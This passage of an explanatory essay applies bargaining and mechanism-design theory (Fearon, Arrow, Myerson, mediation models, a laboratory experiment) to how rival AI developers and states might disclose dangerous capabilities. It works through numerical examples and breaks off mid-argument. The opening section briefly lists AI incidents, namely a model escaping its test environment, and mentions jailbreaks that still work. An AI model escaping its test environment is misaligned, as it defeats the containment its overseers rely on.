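# How rival AI developers and states can disclose dangerous capabilities without having the disclosure used against them

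## What rivals hide, and how a disclosure can be used against the discloser

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, and the governments that fund or use them, know things about those systems that nobody else does. A developer learns from its own tests whether a new model can find software flaws or help someone design a pathogen, often well before outsiders can try the model. A government knows how many AI chips its military programmes run and how far the work has progressed. Rivals need some of this information before they can agree on safety measures. Two developers, for example, can hardly promise to halt at a dangerous capability if neither will say how close it is to reaching it. But disclosure may harm the party that makes it, so economists, cryptographers, lawyers and scholars of war have each proposed ways to obtain the information while protecting that party.

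Game theorists use the term *private information* for what one party knows about itself and the others do not. The developer or state that reveals it is the *discloser*.

### Three kinds of private information

The most obvious secret is what a system can do. In *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, Mulani and Whittlestone listed what a government would want to know about a new model before its release: the results of every capability test, including tests for skill at cyberattack and weapon design, and the amount, type and location of the computing hardware used to train it. They wrote after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 without the details of computing power and design that developers had usually published until then. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons.

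Developers and states also know about incidents involving their systems, such as a model escaping its test environment or a thief copying its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). And they know where their safeguards are weak, including which jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its restrictions) still work. Each kind of information can be abused in a different way. Rivals can use test results to judge where a developer stands in the race, and incidents to assign blame. Attackers can exploit a weak safeguard until it is fixed.

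Leading AI developers already share some information through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. According to the forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, its members signed an agreement in March 2025 to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern". The forum's *Progress Update* reports that they have done so and gives jailbreak collections and safety protocols as examples, though this is the forum's own account of its members. The "threats" are attempts by outsiders to break into or manipulate a model, which are less embarrassing for a developer to report than an accident it caused itself.

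### Four ways to get hurt

A rival may copy the method that a disclosure describes. If a developer warns its competitors that a certain training technique produces models that break into computer systems, the warning is of little use unless it identifies the technique, but a competitor that knows the technique can use it. In *AI Verification*, an essay on how rivals could check one another's compliance with AI rules, Harack (2026) writes that companies fear losing such core insights through openness. States have the same worry about each other. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) points out that a safety advance can make a system fitter for deployment, so a state that teaches a rival to build more reliable models may give the rival's military the reliability it lacked.

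A disclosure can also weaken the discloser's position in negotiations, even if rivals learn no methods from it. Suppose several developers are discussing a common testing period before release, and one admits that its next model is six months from ready. The others can see that it would lose little by waiting, so they may press it to wait longer or to give up something else. Similarly, a state that admits its programme is falling behind can expect its rival to hold out for a freeze that preserves the gap.

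A disclosure can also help attackers. A developer that describes an unrepaired jailbreak to a dozen companies has to trust everyone there who reads the description. States can also risk physical attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) discusses a regime in which countries deter one another from dangerous AI projects by threatening sabotage, and suggests that secret data centres would become much less likely if world powers tracked the location of all AI chips. A saboteur could use the same location records to find data centres to attack.

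Finally, an authority or a court may punish the discloser. If a developer reports that its model helped a tester plan an attack, a regulator might block the release or a plaintiff might cite the report in a lawsuit. A government that admits to an accident in a state laboratory might face sanctions or tighter limits on the chips it can import. The prospect of punishment can also cause harm before anyone discloses anything. Mulani and Whittlestone worried that a reporting scheme would discourage labs from running tests that might reveal a risk, and thought that assurances about how officials may use the information, perhaps with protection from liability, could help. They interviewed policy researchers, officials and laboratory staff but cite no case of a lab that suffered for a report, so their list is better evidence of what people in the field fear than of how often those harms occur.

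One disclosure can cause several of these harms at once, and a remedy for one may not prevent another. For example, a promise not to prosecute does not stop a competitor from copying what was disclosed. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage observes in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* that even the evidence a developer would need to show that its system is harmless may compromise security, privacy or intellectual property.

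### Why talk alone fails

Telling a rival only the minimum, without proof, often fails between states. The political scientist James Fearon explained why in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He starts with a puzzle. War is wasteful, so there should always be a settlement that both sides prefer. Suppose two sides are dividing $100. Either can go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking everything. War is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each side, so both prefer any split that leaves each with more than $30. More generally, if side A would win with probability *p*, and war would cost the two sides *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> as shares of the stake, then both (if they are neutral about risk) prefer peace at any split that gives A a share between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>.

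Private information can keep the two sides from seeing this range. If each is sure that it would win, each insists on at least $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy both. They could correct their estimates by pooling what they know, but Fearon argues that each side wants a good bargain as well as peace, which gives it a reason to mislead the other. It may win larger concessions by exaggerating its strength or its will to fight, and it sometimes gains from hiding its strength when showing it would expose a weakness or spoil a surprise.

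Fearon makes the point with a small model. State A decides how much to seize, and state B then accepts or fights. Before A decides, B may announce anything it likes. The announcement is *cheap talk*, a statement that B loses nothing by making and nobody can check. If a particular announcement led A to seize less, every B, resolute or timid, would make it. A therefore learns nothing from it and seizes as much as it would have anyway, so the risk of war is unchanged. Fearon notes that the result assumes A does not choose its demand at random, that cheap talk can matter in other kinds of bargaining, and that long dealings can make a reputation worth keeping. B can also back its words with an act that a bluffer would be unwilling to take, such as mobilising troops, though this can itself make war more likely.

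In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was true and had little effect. The German state secretary Jagow had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

Fearon's example from 1904 is closer to an AI developer's situation. Russian leaders felt almost certain that they could beat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once, and his estimate was better informed, because Japan had superior intelligence about Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved. According to Fearon, most historians think Japan would have compromised if Russia had done so too. But the Russians had no reason to believe an unsupported claim about the quality of Japanese troops, and Japan would have reduced its chances of winning by explaining how it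 planned to win. A developer that wants to convince rivals of its lead has the same problem whenever it can prove that lead only by revealing its method.

Negotiations can still succeed despite these problems. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary but not sufficient for conflict, so the same uncertainty may lead to either war or a settlement.

The economist Kenneth Arrow, in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), described a problem that arises even when the receiver can fully check the information. A buyer cannot know what a piece of information is worth until he has it, "but then he has in effect acquired it without cost". He can also reproduce it at little or no expense, so a single buyer is enough to break the seller's monopoly. Arrow expected the law to help only partly, because an item of information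 is hard to define sharply and any productive use of it reveals some of it. A buyer who may not look first might offer the average value of that sort of information, which is less than an unusually good secret is worth.

Arrow's paradox also applies to AI rivals when the discloser wants a concession instead of a payment. Suppose a developer offers to explain a dangerous training technique if the others promise to restrict their own work. They cannot judge the offer without seeing the technique, and once they have seen it, the developer has nothing left to trade. *NDAI Agreements* (2025) models this as expropriation after disclosure and finds that inventors who foresee it reveal little or nothing. The paradox matters less when the discloser does not mind being copied. Arrow noted that the difficulty of keeping knowledge to oneself is an advantage when the aim is to spread knowledge that already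 exists. For example, a developer that fixes a common jailbreak probably loses little if its rivals adopt the fix.

### Rules that make honesty pay

If a bare claim persuades nobody and a full proof reveals the secret, the parties might still change the rules for disclosure. A *mechanism* is a set of rules that turns the parties' reports into an outcome. The definition comes from the economist Leonid Hurwicz. *Mechanism Design Theory* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2007) applies it to markets, auctions and committees. A treaty that sets each country's limits from its own declarations would also count. A mechanism is *incentive compatible* if no party gains by lying in its reports. It satisfies the *participation constraint* if no party does better by staying out, which matters a great deal among sovereign states because nobody can make them join.

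*Commitment* is the ability to bind oneself now to an action that one may later prefer not to take. Fearon's second explanation for war is a lack of commitment. Even when both sides know everything, a rising state cannot bind itself to modest demands once it has grown stronger, so a declining state may attack while it still can. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both of Fearon's explanations to states racing towards AI far beyond human ability, and puts more weight on the lack of commitment. If that is right, honest disclosure would not remove the danger, and news that a rival is about to pull ahead might set off an attack.

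Staying silent also requires a commitment to do so whatever the facts turn out to be. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes a game in which an AI learns whether a defender is strong or weak and can prove it publicly to a would-be attacker. On average, the defender would do better if the AI always stayed silent. But when the defender is strong, proving it prevents the attack, so the AI has a strong reason to disclose it. An attacker who sees no proof can then conclude that the defender is weak.

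The last distinction is whose payoff a secret affects. Milgrom, an auction theorist, calls values *private* if what an outcome is worth to a player depends only on that player's own information. How much a developer would lose from a six-month pause is roughly a private value. Values are *interdependent* if one party's secret also changes the other side's payoff, as the power of a hidden cyberweapon does.

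In his Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, Myerson (2007) analyses a sale between two people with private values, and his numbers can be applied to two AI developers. One plans a release, and the other would pay it to postpone, setting aside competition law. Each developer is equally likely to be ahead or behind in its own work, and only it knows which. Postponing costs the releasing developer $80 million if it is ahead and nothing if it is behind, because its model would not have been ready anyway. The delay is worth $20 million to the other developer if it is ahead and $100 million if it is behind and needs the time.

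A mediator asks each developer in confidence whether it is ahead or behind. It recommends a deal whenever the delay is worth more to the partner than it costs the releasing developer, at a price halfway between that value and that cost. The plan rewards lying, although it looks fair. A releasing developer that is behind and says so receives $10 million from a partner that is ahead and $50 million from one that is behind, an average of $30 million. If it claims to be ahead, it gets no deal with a partner that is ahead but $90 million from one that is behind, an average of $45 million.

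The mediator can repair the plan by making it less profitable to claim to be ahead. Let *q* be the probability that it recommends a deal when exactly one developer reports being ahead, and let *y* be the profit, in millions of dollars, that the deal leaves to the one that is behind. A developer that is behind earns ½*qy* + ½ × 50 if it reports honestly and ½*q*(100 − *y*) if it lies, so it does at least as well by being honest when *q* ≤ 25/(50 − *y*). The participation constraint keeps *y* at 20 or below, because a developer that is ahead would otherwise lose by the deal. With *y* = 20, *q* can be as high as 5/6, at which point a developer that is behind earns $33.3 million whether it is honest or lies.

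To keep both developers honest, the mediator must let a deal fail in one out of six cases where one developer is ahead and the other behind, even though the deal would have benefited both. It must be able to commit to doing so. It must also hear the two separately, because a releasing developer that already knew its partner had reported being behind would earn $50 million by being honest and about $67 million, on average, by lying.

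The *revelation principle* helps us work out whether a more elaborate procedure, such as several rounds of talks or a treaty, could do better. An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour from which nobody gains by departing alone. For any equilibrium in any institution, there is a plan with the same results in which everyone reports honestly to a trustworthy mediator and follows its recommendations. Suppose that under some treaty a developer that is behind does best by claiming to be ahead. A mediator could replace the treaty by taking honest reports, working out what each developer would have claimed, and applying the treaty's rules to those claims. The developer would then get the same result by being honest as it would have got by lying under the treaty. If it could gain by deceiving the mediator, it could also have gained by making a different claim under the treaty, so the original behaviour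 would not have been an equilibrium. We therefore need to search only the honest plans. In the example, no procedure that treats the two developers alike and leaves neither worse off can raise the chance of a deal between unequal partners above five in six.

The principle has limits. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that a plan with a good equilibrium may also have bad ones, and the participants might end up in one of those. *Keeping the Agents in the Dark* (Attar, Campioni and colleagues, 2025) shows that when several designers compete, standard mechanisms miss some outcomes, because a designer can privately tell different participants different things about how its rules work. Governments with rival reporting schemes would be competing designers in this sense. Honest reports are even harder to secure when participants' values are interdependent, as is common among AI developers,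 because one company's lead changes what a delay is worth to all the others.

There are four competing positions on how to handle this problem. The first is to use a trusted mediator who hears each side in private. The second is to use cryptography and protected hardware, which Harack argues can let one party prove a result about its data without showing the data. The third is legal protection, and the Frontier Model Forum (2026) calls for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage companies to share. The fourth is deliberate silence, on the ground that some information does harm as soon as a rival has it. Supporters of these positions disagree about whether anyone can separate what safety requires from what a rival can exploit, whether rivals can check a disclosure, what they may infer from a refusal, and how long any protection lasts once the information is out.

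## The case for a mediator who meets each side in private

A *mediator* is a third party that collects reports from the two sides of a dispute and recommends a settlement, which either side may refuse. Supporters of mediation argue that a mediator can make conflict less likely even if it has no power over the parties, no money to offer them and no knowledge of its own. It only has to meet each side in private and control what each learns about the other. It can then base its proposal on both sides' secrets without fully revealing either side's.

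*Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) traces this argument to a 1991 book by Myerson. A party that would fight an opponent it knew to be weak may accept a compromise when it is unsure of the opponent's strength. A weak party that admits its weakness directly to its opponent removes that uncertainty, but a mediator who hears the admission in private can sometimes keep the opponent unsure. Casella and colleagues call this *obfuscation*.

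Mediators have long met the parties separately. Lawyers call such a meeting a *caucus*, and diplomats call the practice shuttle diplomacy. It became popular after Henry Kissinger's efforts in the Middle East in the early 1970s. Gottardi and Mezzetti (2024), in *Shuttle diplomacy*, give the example of Ken Feinberg, whom an American judge appointed in 2019 to seek a settlement between Bayer and more than 13,000 plaintiffs who blamed its weedkiller Roundup for their cancers. A mediator like Feinberg carries selected information from one side to the other and gives each side an expert's view of its own case.

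Casella and colleagues also cite Brown and Ayres (1994), an article for practising lawyers that describes concrete ways for a mediator to commit itself to abandoning a case. A mediator might want to do this because, as a simple model of conflict shows, it cannot expect honest reports if it never gives up.

### Two parties, each strong or weak

*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) turned Myerson's idea into a model of war. Two parties dispute how to divide a pie of size 1, which shrinks to θ < 1 if they fight. Each party is strong with probability *q* and weak otherwise, and only that party knows which. If two parties of equal strength fight, each can expect θ/2. A strong party that fights a weak one can expect more than half of the original pie, so it would rather fight than split evenly.

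Each party privately tells the mediator, without evidence, that it is strong or weak. The mediator then proposes a division or quits. Conflict follows if the mediator quits or either party refuses the proposal. To make conflict as rare as possible, the mediator commits in advance to a plan that links its proposals to the parties' reports.

In an AI dispute, the pie might be a total allowance of computing power for two states to divide under a treaty, and a fight might be an unrestrained race that destroys part of what both hoped to gain. The strong state would be the one with the better hidden capabilities. Values in the model are interdependent, meaning that each side's payoff from a fight depends on the other's strength. This matters because Fey and Ramsay found that separate meetings add nothing to direct talk when the parties' secrets concern only their own costs of war.

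In the model, a developer needs to tell the mediator only "strong" or "weak" and never has to describe its methods, which is attractive if it fears being copied. The mediator cannot check the answer, so the plan itself must give the parties a reason to be honest.

### A worked case

Suppose conflict destroys 30% of the pie (θ = 0.7), a strong party always beats a weak one, and each party is equally likely to be strong or weak (*q* = 0.5). A strong party then gets 0.7 from fighting a weak one and 0.35 from fighting a strong one. The average is 0.525, so a strong party that knows nothing about its opponent refuses an even split. A weak party gets 0.35 from fighting another weak one and nothing from fighting a strong one.

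If nobody exchanges information, the best fixed proposal gives 0.7 to one party and 0.3 to the other. The party offered 0.3 accepts if it is weak and fights if it is strong, so half of all disputes end in conflict.

Direct talk improves on this. Suppose both parties announce their strength at the same time. Two weak parties split evenly, and a strong party takes 0.7 from a weak one, which is the least it will accept once it knows that its opponent is weak. Two strong parties split evenly with probability *h*, and otherwise the talks fail; a lottery that both sides can watch could decide this. A weak party that admits its weakness gets 0.5 from a weak opponent and 0.3 from a strong one, an average of 0.4. If it claims to be strong, it gets 0.7 from a weak opponent and an average of 0.5*h* from a strong one, for an overall average of 0.35 + 0.25*h*. Lying is therefore no better than honesty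 only if *h* is at most 0.2. This means the talks must fail in at least four out of five meetings between strong parties, so conflict occurs in at least 20% of all disputes.

The mediator can do better by reducing what a weak party gains from claiming to be strong. Suppose that when a strong party faces a weak one, the mediator proposes an even split with probability *m* and the 0.7–0.3 split otherwise. An honest weak party now gets 0.4 + 0.1*m*, and one that claims to be strong gets 0.35 − 0.1*m* + 0.25*h*. A weak party therefore has no incentive to lie as long as *h* ≤ 0.2 + 0.8*m*. The more often the mediator proposes an even split to an unequal pair, the less often it has to quit when both claim to be strong.

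However, a strong party must be willing to accept the even split, and it cannot tell from the proposal whether its opponent is also strong. By accepting, it gains 0.15 against a strong opponent, because it gets 0.5 instead of 0.35, and loses 0.2 against a weak one. It will accept as long as 0.15*h* ≥ 0.2*m*, so *m* can be at most three quarters of *h*. Together, the two conditions give *h* = 0.5 and *m* = 0.375, which agrees with Hörner and colleagues' general formulas.

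| Parties | Share of disputes | Best mediation | Best honest direct talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both weak | 25% | Even split | Even split |
| One strong, one weak | 50% | 0.7–0.3 with probability 5/8, even split with probability 3/8 | 0.7–0.3 |
| Both strong | 25% | Even split with probability 1/2, otherwise the mediator quits | Even split with probability 1/5, otherwise the talks fail |
| Conflict in all disputes | | 12.5% | 20% |

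A strong party has no reason to refuse the even split. Among 16 strong parties, 8 would face a strong opponent and 8 a weak one. The mediator proposes an even split to 4 of those facing a strong opponent and 3 of those facing a weak one. If all 7 fought, the 4 would get 0.35 each and the 3 would get 0.7 each. That averages exactly 0.5, the same as they would get by accepting.

A weak party gets only partial secrecy from this plan. The other 5 strong parties with weak opponents receive an offer of 0.7, so they can infer that their opponent reported being weak. But that offer is as much as they could win by fighting, so they have no reason to use the information against the weak party in this dispute.

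Hörner and colleagues prove that a single round of direct talks cannot match the mediator here, even if the parties sometimes lie. Their simulations suggest that another round would not help, though they have no proof for talks of unlimited length.

### Why binding power adds nothing

An *arbitrator* is a third party whose decision binds those who agreed to take part, so it might be expected to prevent more conflicts than a mediator, whose terms the parties can reject. In the worked case, the best arbitrator would award a strong party 0.625 against a weak one. A mediator that simply proposed 0.625 would fail, because the strong party could get 0.7 by fighting once it knew that its opponent was weak.

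The mediator's mixture of proposals has the same value, though. A strong party with a weak opponent receives 0.7 five times out of eight and 0.5 three times out of eight, which averages 0.625. Neither proposal gives it a reason to fight, because it cannot tell whether an even split comes from a strong–strong pair or an unequal one. Everyone therefore expects the same payoff as under the arbitrator, and conflict is equally rare. To keep weak parties honest, the arbitrator must also let half of the strong–strong cases end in conflict, so its power to impose a settlement doesn't help there.

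Hörner and colleagues prove that this holds throughout their model. It is perhaps the best argument for mediation between states, which are unlikely to submit their AI programmes to a tribunal. In the working-paper version of *Mediation and Peace*, Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2011) more cautiously allow that the result may depend on the model having only two levels of strength. AI programmes can differ by much smaller degrees.

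The mediator's advantage over direct talk also depends on *q*, how common strong parties are. With θ = 0.7 and a strong party that always beats a weak one, mediation helps when *q* is between 40% and about 57%. Above that range, strong opponents are so common that even a strong party accepts an even split without talks. Below it, a strong party offered an even split would think its opponent too likely to be weak, so obfuscation fails and honest direct talk can in principle do just as well.

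When conflict is more destructive, the mediator has to discourage the opposite lie, in which a strong party claims to be weak, waits for an even offer that shows its opponent to be weak too, and then attacks. The mediator can do this by sometimes proposing an uneven split to two weak parties. A strong party that has pretended to be weak and receives the smaller share will then think it probably faces a strong opponent, and will prefer not to fight. If strong parties always defeat weak ones, this matters once conflict destroys more than a third of what is being divided, and mediation then works better than direct talk wherever an even split would not already secure peace. So the case for a mediator is stronger if an AI race would do great harm to everyone.

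### Quitting on purpose

The mediator must sometimes quit when both parties are strong, even though both would prefer an even split to a fight. If it never quit in the worked case, a weak party would expect at least 0.525 from claiming to be strong and at most 0.475 from being honest. Every weak party would then lie, and the mediator would learn nothing from the reports. Hörner and colleagues acknowledge that a mediator unable to commit to quitting may do no better than direct talk between the parties.

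Professional mediators' reputations help them keep such a commitment, and some set deadlines. In the working paper, Hörner and colleagues mention that George Mitchell used a deadline in the Northern Ireland negotiations, and they quote Avi Gil, an architect of the Oslo peace process, who called a deadline "a great but risky tool". It can force a decision, but it loses its meaning if it passes without consequence. These examples show that mediators sometimes threaten to leave, but not that a mediator can quit with a chosen probability after hearing two particular reports, as the model requires.

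The parties could also undermine the plan by negotiating again after the mediator leaves. If a mediator quits only when both sides claim to be strong, each side learns from the departure that the other made the same claim, and an even split would now suit both. A weak party that expected this second negotiation would have less to fear from claiming strength. Hörner and colleagues doubt that parties who failed to agree with a mediator's help would negotiate again on their own. That is less obvious for AI developers, because a failed mediation would probably lead to months of racing, during which they could easily resume talks.

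The strong party also has little to gain from mediation. In the worked case it expects 0.525, which is exactly what it would get by fighting whoever it met and less than the 0.54 it would expect under the best direct talk. A weak party expects 0.175 if it always has to fight, 0.4 under direct talk and 0.4375 under mediation. The developer that is furthest ahead, whose participation the others may want most, therefore has no positive reason to attend. When Hörner and colleagues let the parties choose between the mediator and direct talk after learning their own strength, they found equilibria in which both always choose the mediator and others in which mediation never happens.

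Mediators took part in 30% of international crises between 1918 and 2001, and in 46% of those between 1990 and 2001, according to figures that Hörner and colleagues take from a crisis database. Less than a third of the mediators were single states, which often have money, force or a side they favour. States clearly find mediators acceptable, but we cannot tell from these figures how many wars the mediators prevented or whether obfuscation helped.

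### A test in the laboratory

Casella and colleagues tested the model on 144 people, mostly undergraduates at Columbia University and Barnard College, in 12 sessions. Each pair divided 100 points, which shrank to 70 if they fought, and a strong player always beat a weak one. The probability of being strong was 1/2 in half of the sessions, as in the worked case, and 1/3 in the other half. Participants changed partners at random after each round and earned $28 on average.

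Each group played 20 rounds in which partners sent messages directly to each other before making their demands, and another 20 with a computer as mediator. The computer received the messages in confidence and followed the plan that Hörner and colleagues had shown to be best. It did this automatically and the plan stayed on a screen in front of the players, so nobody had to wonder whether the mediator would follow it. The researchers varied the order of the two treatments between sessions so that practice would not favour either.

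| Result | Strong with probability 1/2 | Strong with probability 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak players honest in direct talk | 31% | 30% |
| Weak players honest with the computer mediator | 57% | 64% |
| Peace after direct talk | 57% | 49% |
| Peace with the computer mediator | 55% | 46% |
| Peace if everyone followed the best plan | 87.5% | 77.8% |

Weak players were about twice as willing to admit their weakness to the mediator as to an opponent. This supports an important part of the case for separate meetings, but peace was no more frequent with the mediator. The small differences in the table are not statistically significant.

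When strong and weak players were equally common, there were two main reasons for this. Many weak players still claimed to be strong, so the computer received two claims of strength more often and quit more often. Strong players who had reported honestly also rejected more than a third of the even splits the computer proposed to them.

The rejections can be rational. If everyone else is honest, a strong player offered an even split does equally well by accepting or fighting, so any lying can make fighting the better choice. Suppose that one weak player in ten claims to be strong. The computer proposes an even split to two self-declared strong players half of the time, but to a declared strong–weak pair only three times in eight. A strong player is therefore more likely to be offered an even split when facing a weak player who lies than when facing one who is honest. A strong player who receives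 this offer should now think it slightly more likely that the opponent is weak, which raises the value of fighting from 0.5 to about 0.503 and makes it better to refuse.

Once strong players expect one another to refuse, refusing becomes even more attractive. If strong opponents will fight anyway, a strong player's acceptance matters only when the opponent is weak, and then the strong player would rather fight. Even if nearly everyone were honest, the chance of peace would fall from 87.5% to about 56%. Casella and colleagues prove that this sudden drop occurs wherever the best plan uses obfuscation. They also show that strong players might all refuse even if everyone were honest, since the plan has more than one equilibrium.

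The players only partly followed this logic. Strong players accepted just under 60% of even splits, although the theory predicted that with so much lying they would refuse them all. Casella and colleagues considered whether a dislike of risk explained this but found little sign of it in the players' other choices. A simpler explanation is that a player who made the mistake of lying or refusing a reasonable offer usually lost only a small amount, even though the two players together lost a lot if a fight broke out. Any plan that works by making people indifferent between their options has this problem, because each person loses little by choosing the wrong one.

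The best plan does not use obfuscation when players are strong with probability 1/3. In those sessions, an honest strong player received either an offer of 70 or no offer. Peace was still much less common than the theory predicts, so obfuscation cannot be the whole explanation. The shortfall arose mostly because weak players claimed to be strong and because strong players who had hidden their strength refused the even splits they were offered.

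The experiment is better evidence against this particular plan than against private meetings in general, because the computer followed the plan that would be best if everyone were perfectly honest, and that plan leaves no margin for error. The plan could also fail with governments. The players were students with little experience of the game and little money at stake, while governments would have expert advisers, but those advisers would also tell them that the other side might lie, and that suspicion is enough to break the plan.

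The same model allows a plan that tolerates more lying. If the mediator in the worked case proposes an even split to three eighths of strong–strong pairs and a quarter of unequal pairs, a strong party offered an even split would get 0.49 by fighting, so it is better off accepting. A weak party also does slightly better by being honest. If everyone were honest, conflict would occur in 15.6% of disputes, which is worse than 12.5% but better than 20%. Up to a quarter of weak parties could lie before a strong party gained by refusing, provided that other strong parties were honest and accepted. This margin would not have been enough in the laboratory, where more than a third of weak players failed to report honestly to the computer.

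The mediator could also stop obfuscating and always propose 0.7–0.3 to an unequal pair. Casella and colleagues show that small lies would then not lead honest strong parties to refuse. But the peace rate could reach at most 80%, the same as under the best direct talk, so the mediator would lose its theoretical advantage.

In the same sessions, Casella and colleagues also let participants take turns as mediators with no fixed plan. Peace was rarer than with the computer, at 50% when players were strong with probability 1/2 and 40% when the probability was 1/3. These mediators were beginners with no reputation to protect, so they are a poor guide to how professionals would perform. Blume and co-authors (2019) studied a simpler game in which only one side had a secret. Casella and colleagues report that mediation in that game made people more honest and moderately raised their payoffs. Private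 reporting may therefore help more when only one party has something to hide, for example when a single developer has had an accident that the others don't know about.

### Would mediation encourage an arms race?

So far *q* has been fixed, but a state can make itself stronger by buying more chips or hiring more researchers. If mediation rewarded strength, states might prepare harder for the conflicts it is meant to prevent. Meirowitz and co-authors (2019) studied this problem using the model of Hörner and colleagues and, according to Casella and colleagues, concluded that mediation with obfuscation is the only way to settle international disputes that would not lead to more arming and eventually more conflict.

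The worked case suggests why obfuscation might help. Under the best direct talk, a strong party expects 0.54 and a weak one 0.4, so becoming strong is worth 0.14. Under the best mediation, they expect 0.525 and 0.4375, so becoming strong is worth only 0.0875. The mediator reduces the gain from being strong by sometimes proposing an even split to an unequal pair. A laboratory would then have less reason to spend a fixed sum on catching up with a rival.

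If states do arm, the effect on peace also depends on how they negotiate. In the working paper, Hörner and colleagues find a range in which a larger share of strong parties makes peace more likely under mediation but less likely under direct talks. In the worked case, as the probability of being strong rises from 40% to 57%, the chance of peace rises from 84% to nearly 100% under the best mediation and falls from 84% to 77% under the best direct talks. A strong party is more willing to accept an even split when its opponent is likely to be strong too, so a mediator can propose even splits more often and quit less often.

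Relying on this when designing an AI treaty would be risky. Both results assume that the parties respond to obfuscation as the theory predicts, and Casella and colleagues warn that their findings are a reason for caution about the conclusion of Meirowitz and co-authors. If strong parties refuse even splits as often as the students did, becoming strong may remain more attractive than the model predicts.

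### When the parties do not know their own interests

Each party in these models knows its own strength from the start, but in many disputes the parties are still finding out what a settlement would be worth to them. Gottardi and Mezzetti show that a mediator can then achieve more by meeting each party many times and letting it learn a little at each meeting. Unlike Myerson's mediator, this one must have some expertise, or at least be able to control what the parties find out.

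The model concerns a service that one party could sell to another. For example, one AI developer could postpone a release in return for payment from another (again leaving competition law aside). Suppose the delay would cost the releasing developer between $0 and $100 million and would be worth between $0 and $100 million to the other developer, with every figure equally likely. Neither developer knows its own figure yet. The mediator sets a price of $50 million and arranges private tests for each of them.

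In the first test, each developer learns whether its figure is $0, $100 million or somewhere in between. If neither has found its figure, the mediator narrows the range from both ends and tests again. A developer that finds its figure may stop the tests and decide whether the deal goes ahead at $50 million.

Suppose the range has narrowed to between $20 million and $80 million when the releasing developer finds that the delay would cost it exactly $20 million. It stops and accepts the deal, which earns it $30 million. The partner has not found its own figure, so the delay must be worth at least $20 million to it, and the deal is efficient. If the partner had instead found that the delay was worth only $20 million, it would have stopped and rightly refused, because the delay would have cost the releasing developer at least as much.

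Neither developer gains by stopping early. At this point a partner that has not found its figure expects the delay to be worth $50 million, the same as the price, so it would gain nothing on average by stopping and buying. If it waits, the deal will go ahead only when the delay is worth more to it than it costs the other developer, which happens half of the time. The delay is then worth $60 million to the partner on average, $10 million more than the price, so waiting gives it an expected gain of $5 million. Gottardi and Mezzetti prove that a suitable price and schedule of discoveries always exist if the parties start without private information. If both parties face the same possible values with the same probabilities, the mediator can also divide the expected gains equally.

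This procedure requires less of the parties than obfuscation does, because a developer that has found its figure can safely act on it whatever the other developer does, without having to work out how often its rival lies. The gradual schedule matters, though, because no set of rules can guarantee an efficient outcome if both parties make a single discovery at the same time. The mediator could fully inform one developer first, then tell the other only whether its own value is higher or lower, but the developer that learned first would get the entire gain. Even a little prior knowledge on the other side could make that version fail.

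The gradual version can work if the parties have some prior knowledge, but not if they have a great deal. A price that suits a developer with good early news about its own costs may not suit one with bad news, and if the news differs enough, no single price works for both. The parties must also be willing to accept the decision of whichever one stops the process, or to trade the right to decide back and forth as they learn. Each secret in this model affects only the party that holds it, so the model fits secrets about the cost of a delay much better than secrets about the power of a hidden weapon. AI developers run many of their own tests before they talk to anyone, so a mediator would have to reach them early, while they are still unsure what a pause would cost them.

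## The case that no mediator or mechanism can fully protect a discloser

Private meetings help only if the parties tell a mediator something they would not tell each other. The political scientists Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay doubt that they will. In *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?* (2010), they studied the most common type of mediator, one who can carry messages and suggest terms but cannot threaten or reward anybody. They proved that if this mediator knows only what the parties say, and each party's secret is its own cost of war, then mediation cannot produce any outcome that the parties could not reach by talking directly. Other theorems limit what any set of rules can achieve, with or without a mediator. All these theorems depend on assumptions, and a designer who can relax the right assumption may escape the result.

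### A mediator with no knowledge of its own

Fey and Ramsay start with an example based on Fearon's model. Country 1 demands a share of a prize worth 1, and country 2 accepts or fights. War would reduce country 1's payoff by 0.1 and country 2's by either 0.1 or 0.5, with equal probability. Only country 2 knows which. Suppose country 1 would win with probability 0.4 (Fey and Ramsay do not specify this probability, and its value does not affect the argument).

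War is then worth 0.5 to country 2 if its cost is low and 0.1 if its cost is high. Country 1 can demand 0.5, which country 2 will accept in either case, or 0.9, which it will accept only if its cost is high. The larger demand leads to war half the time. War is worth 0.3 to country 1, so the larger demand gives it an average of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. This is more than the 0.5 it would get from the smaller demand, so country 1 makes the larger demand and runs a 50% risk of war.

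Country 2 would not benefit from announcing its cost, for the reason Fearon gave. If country 1 believed the announcement, country 2 would keep 0.5 by claiming a low cost but only 0.1 by admitting a high one, so it would claim a low cost even if its cost were high.

A mediator does not change this. If the mediator passes on what country 2 says, a high-cost country 2 loses 0.4 by being honest, as it would in direct talks, so it lies. If the mediator keeps the answer to itself, country 2 can safely tell the truth, but country 1 learns nothing and still demands 0.9.

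The mediator's motives don't matter either. A neutral mediator that only wanted peace would always report that country 2's cost was low, because country 1 would then demand less, so country 1 would not believe the report. Andrew Kydd showed in 2003 that a mediator with the right amount of bias can be believable, but he assumed that it already knew country 2's cost. Fey and Ramsay point out that country 2 would never admit a high cost to such a mediator, because country 1 would believe the mediator's report and demand more.

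The general theorem covers any bargaining procedure in which either side can reject the final settlement and fight. The easy half of the proof is that mediation can achieve whatever direct talks can, because the parties can ignore the mediator. The other half shows how the parties could do the mediator's job themselves.

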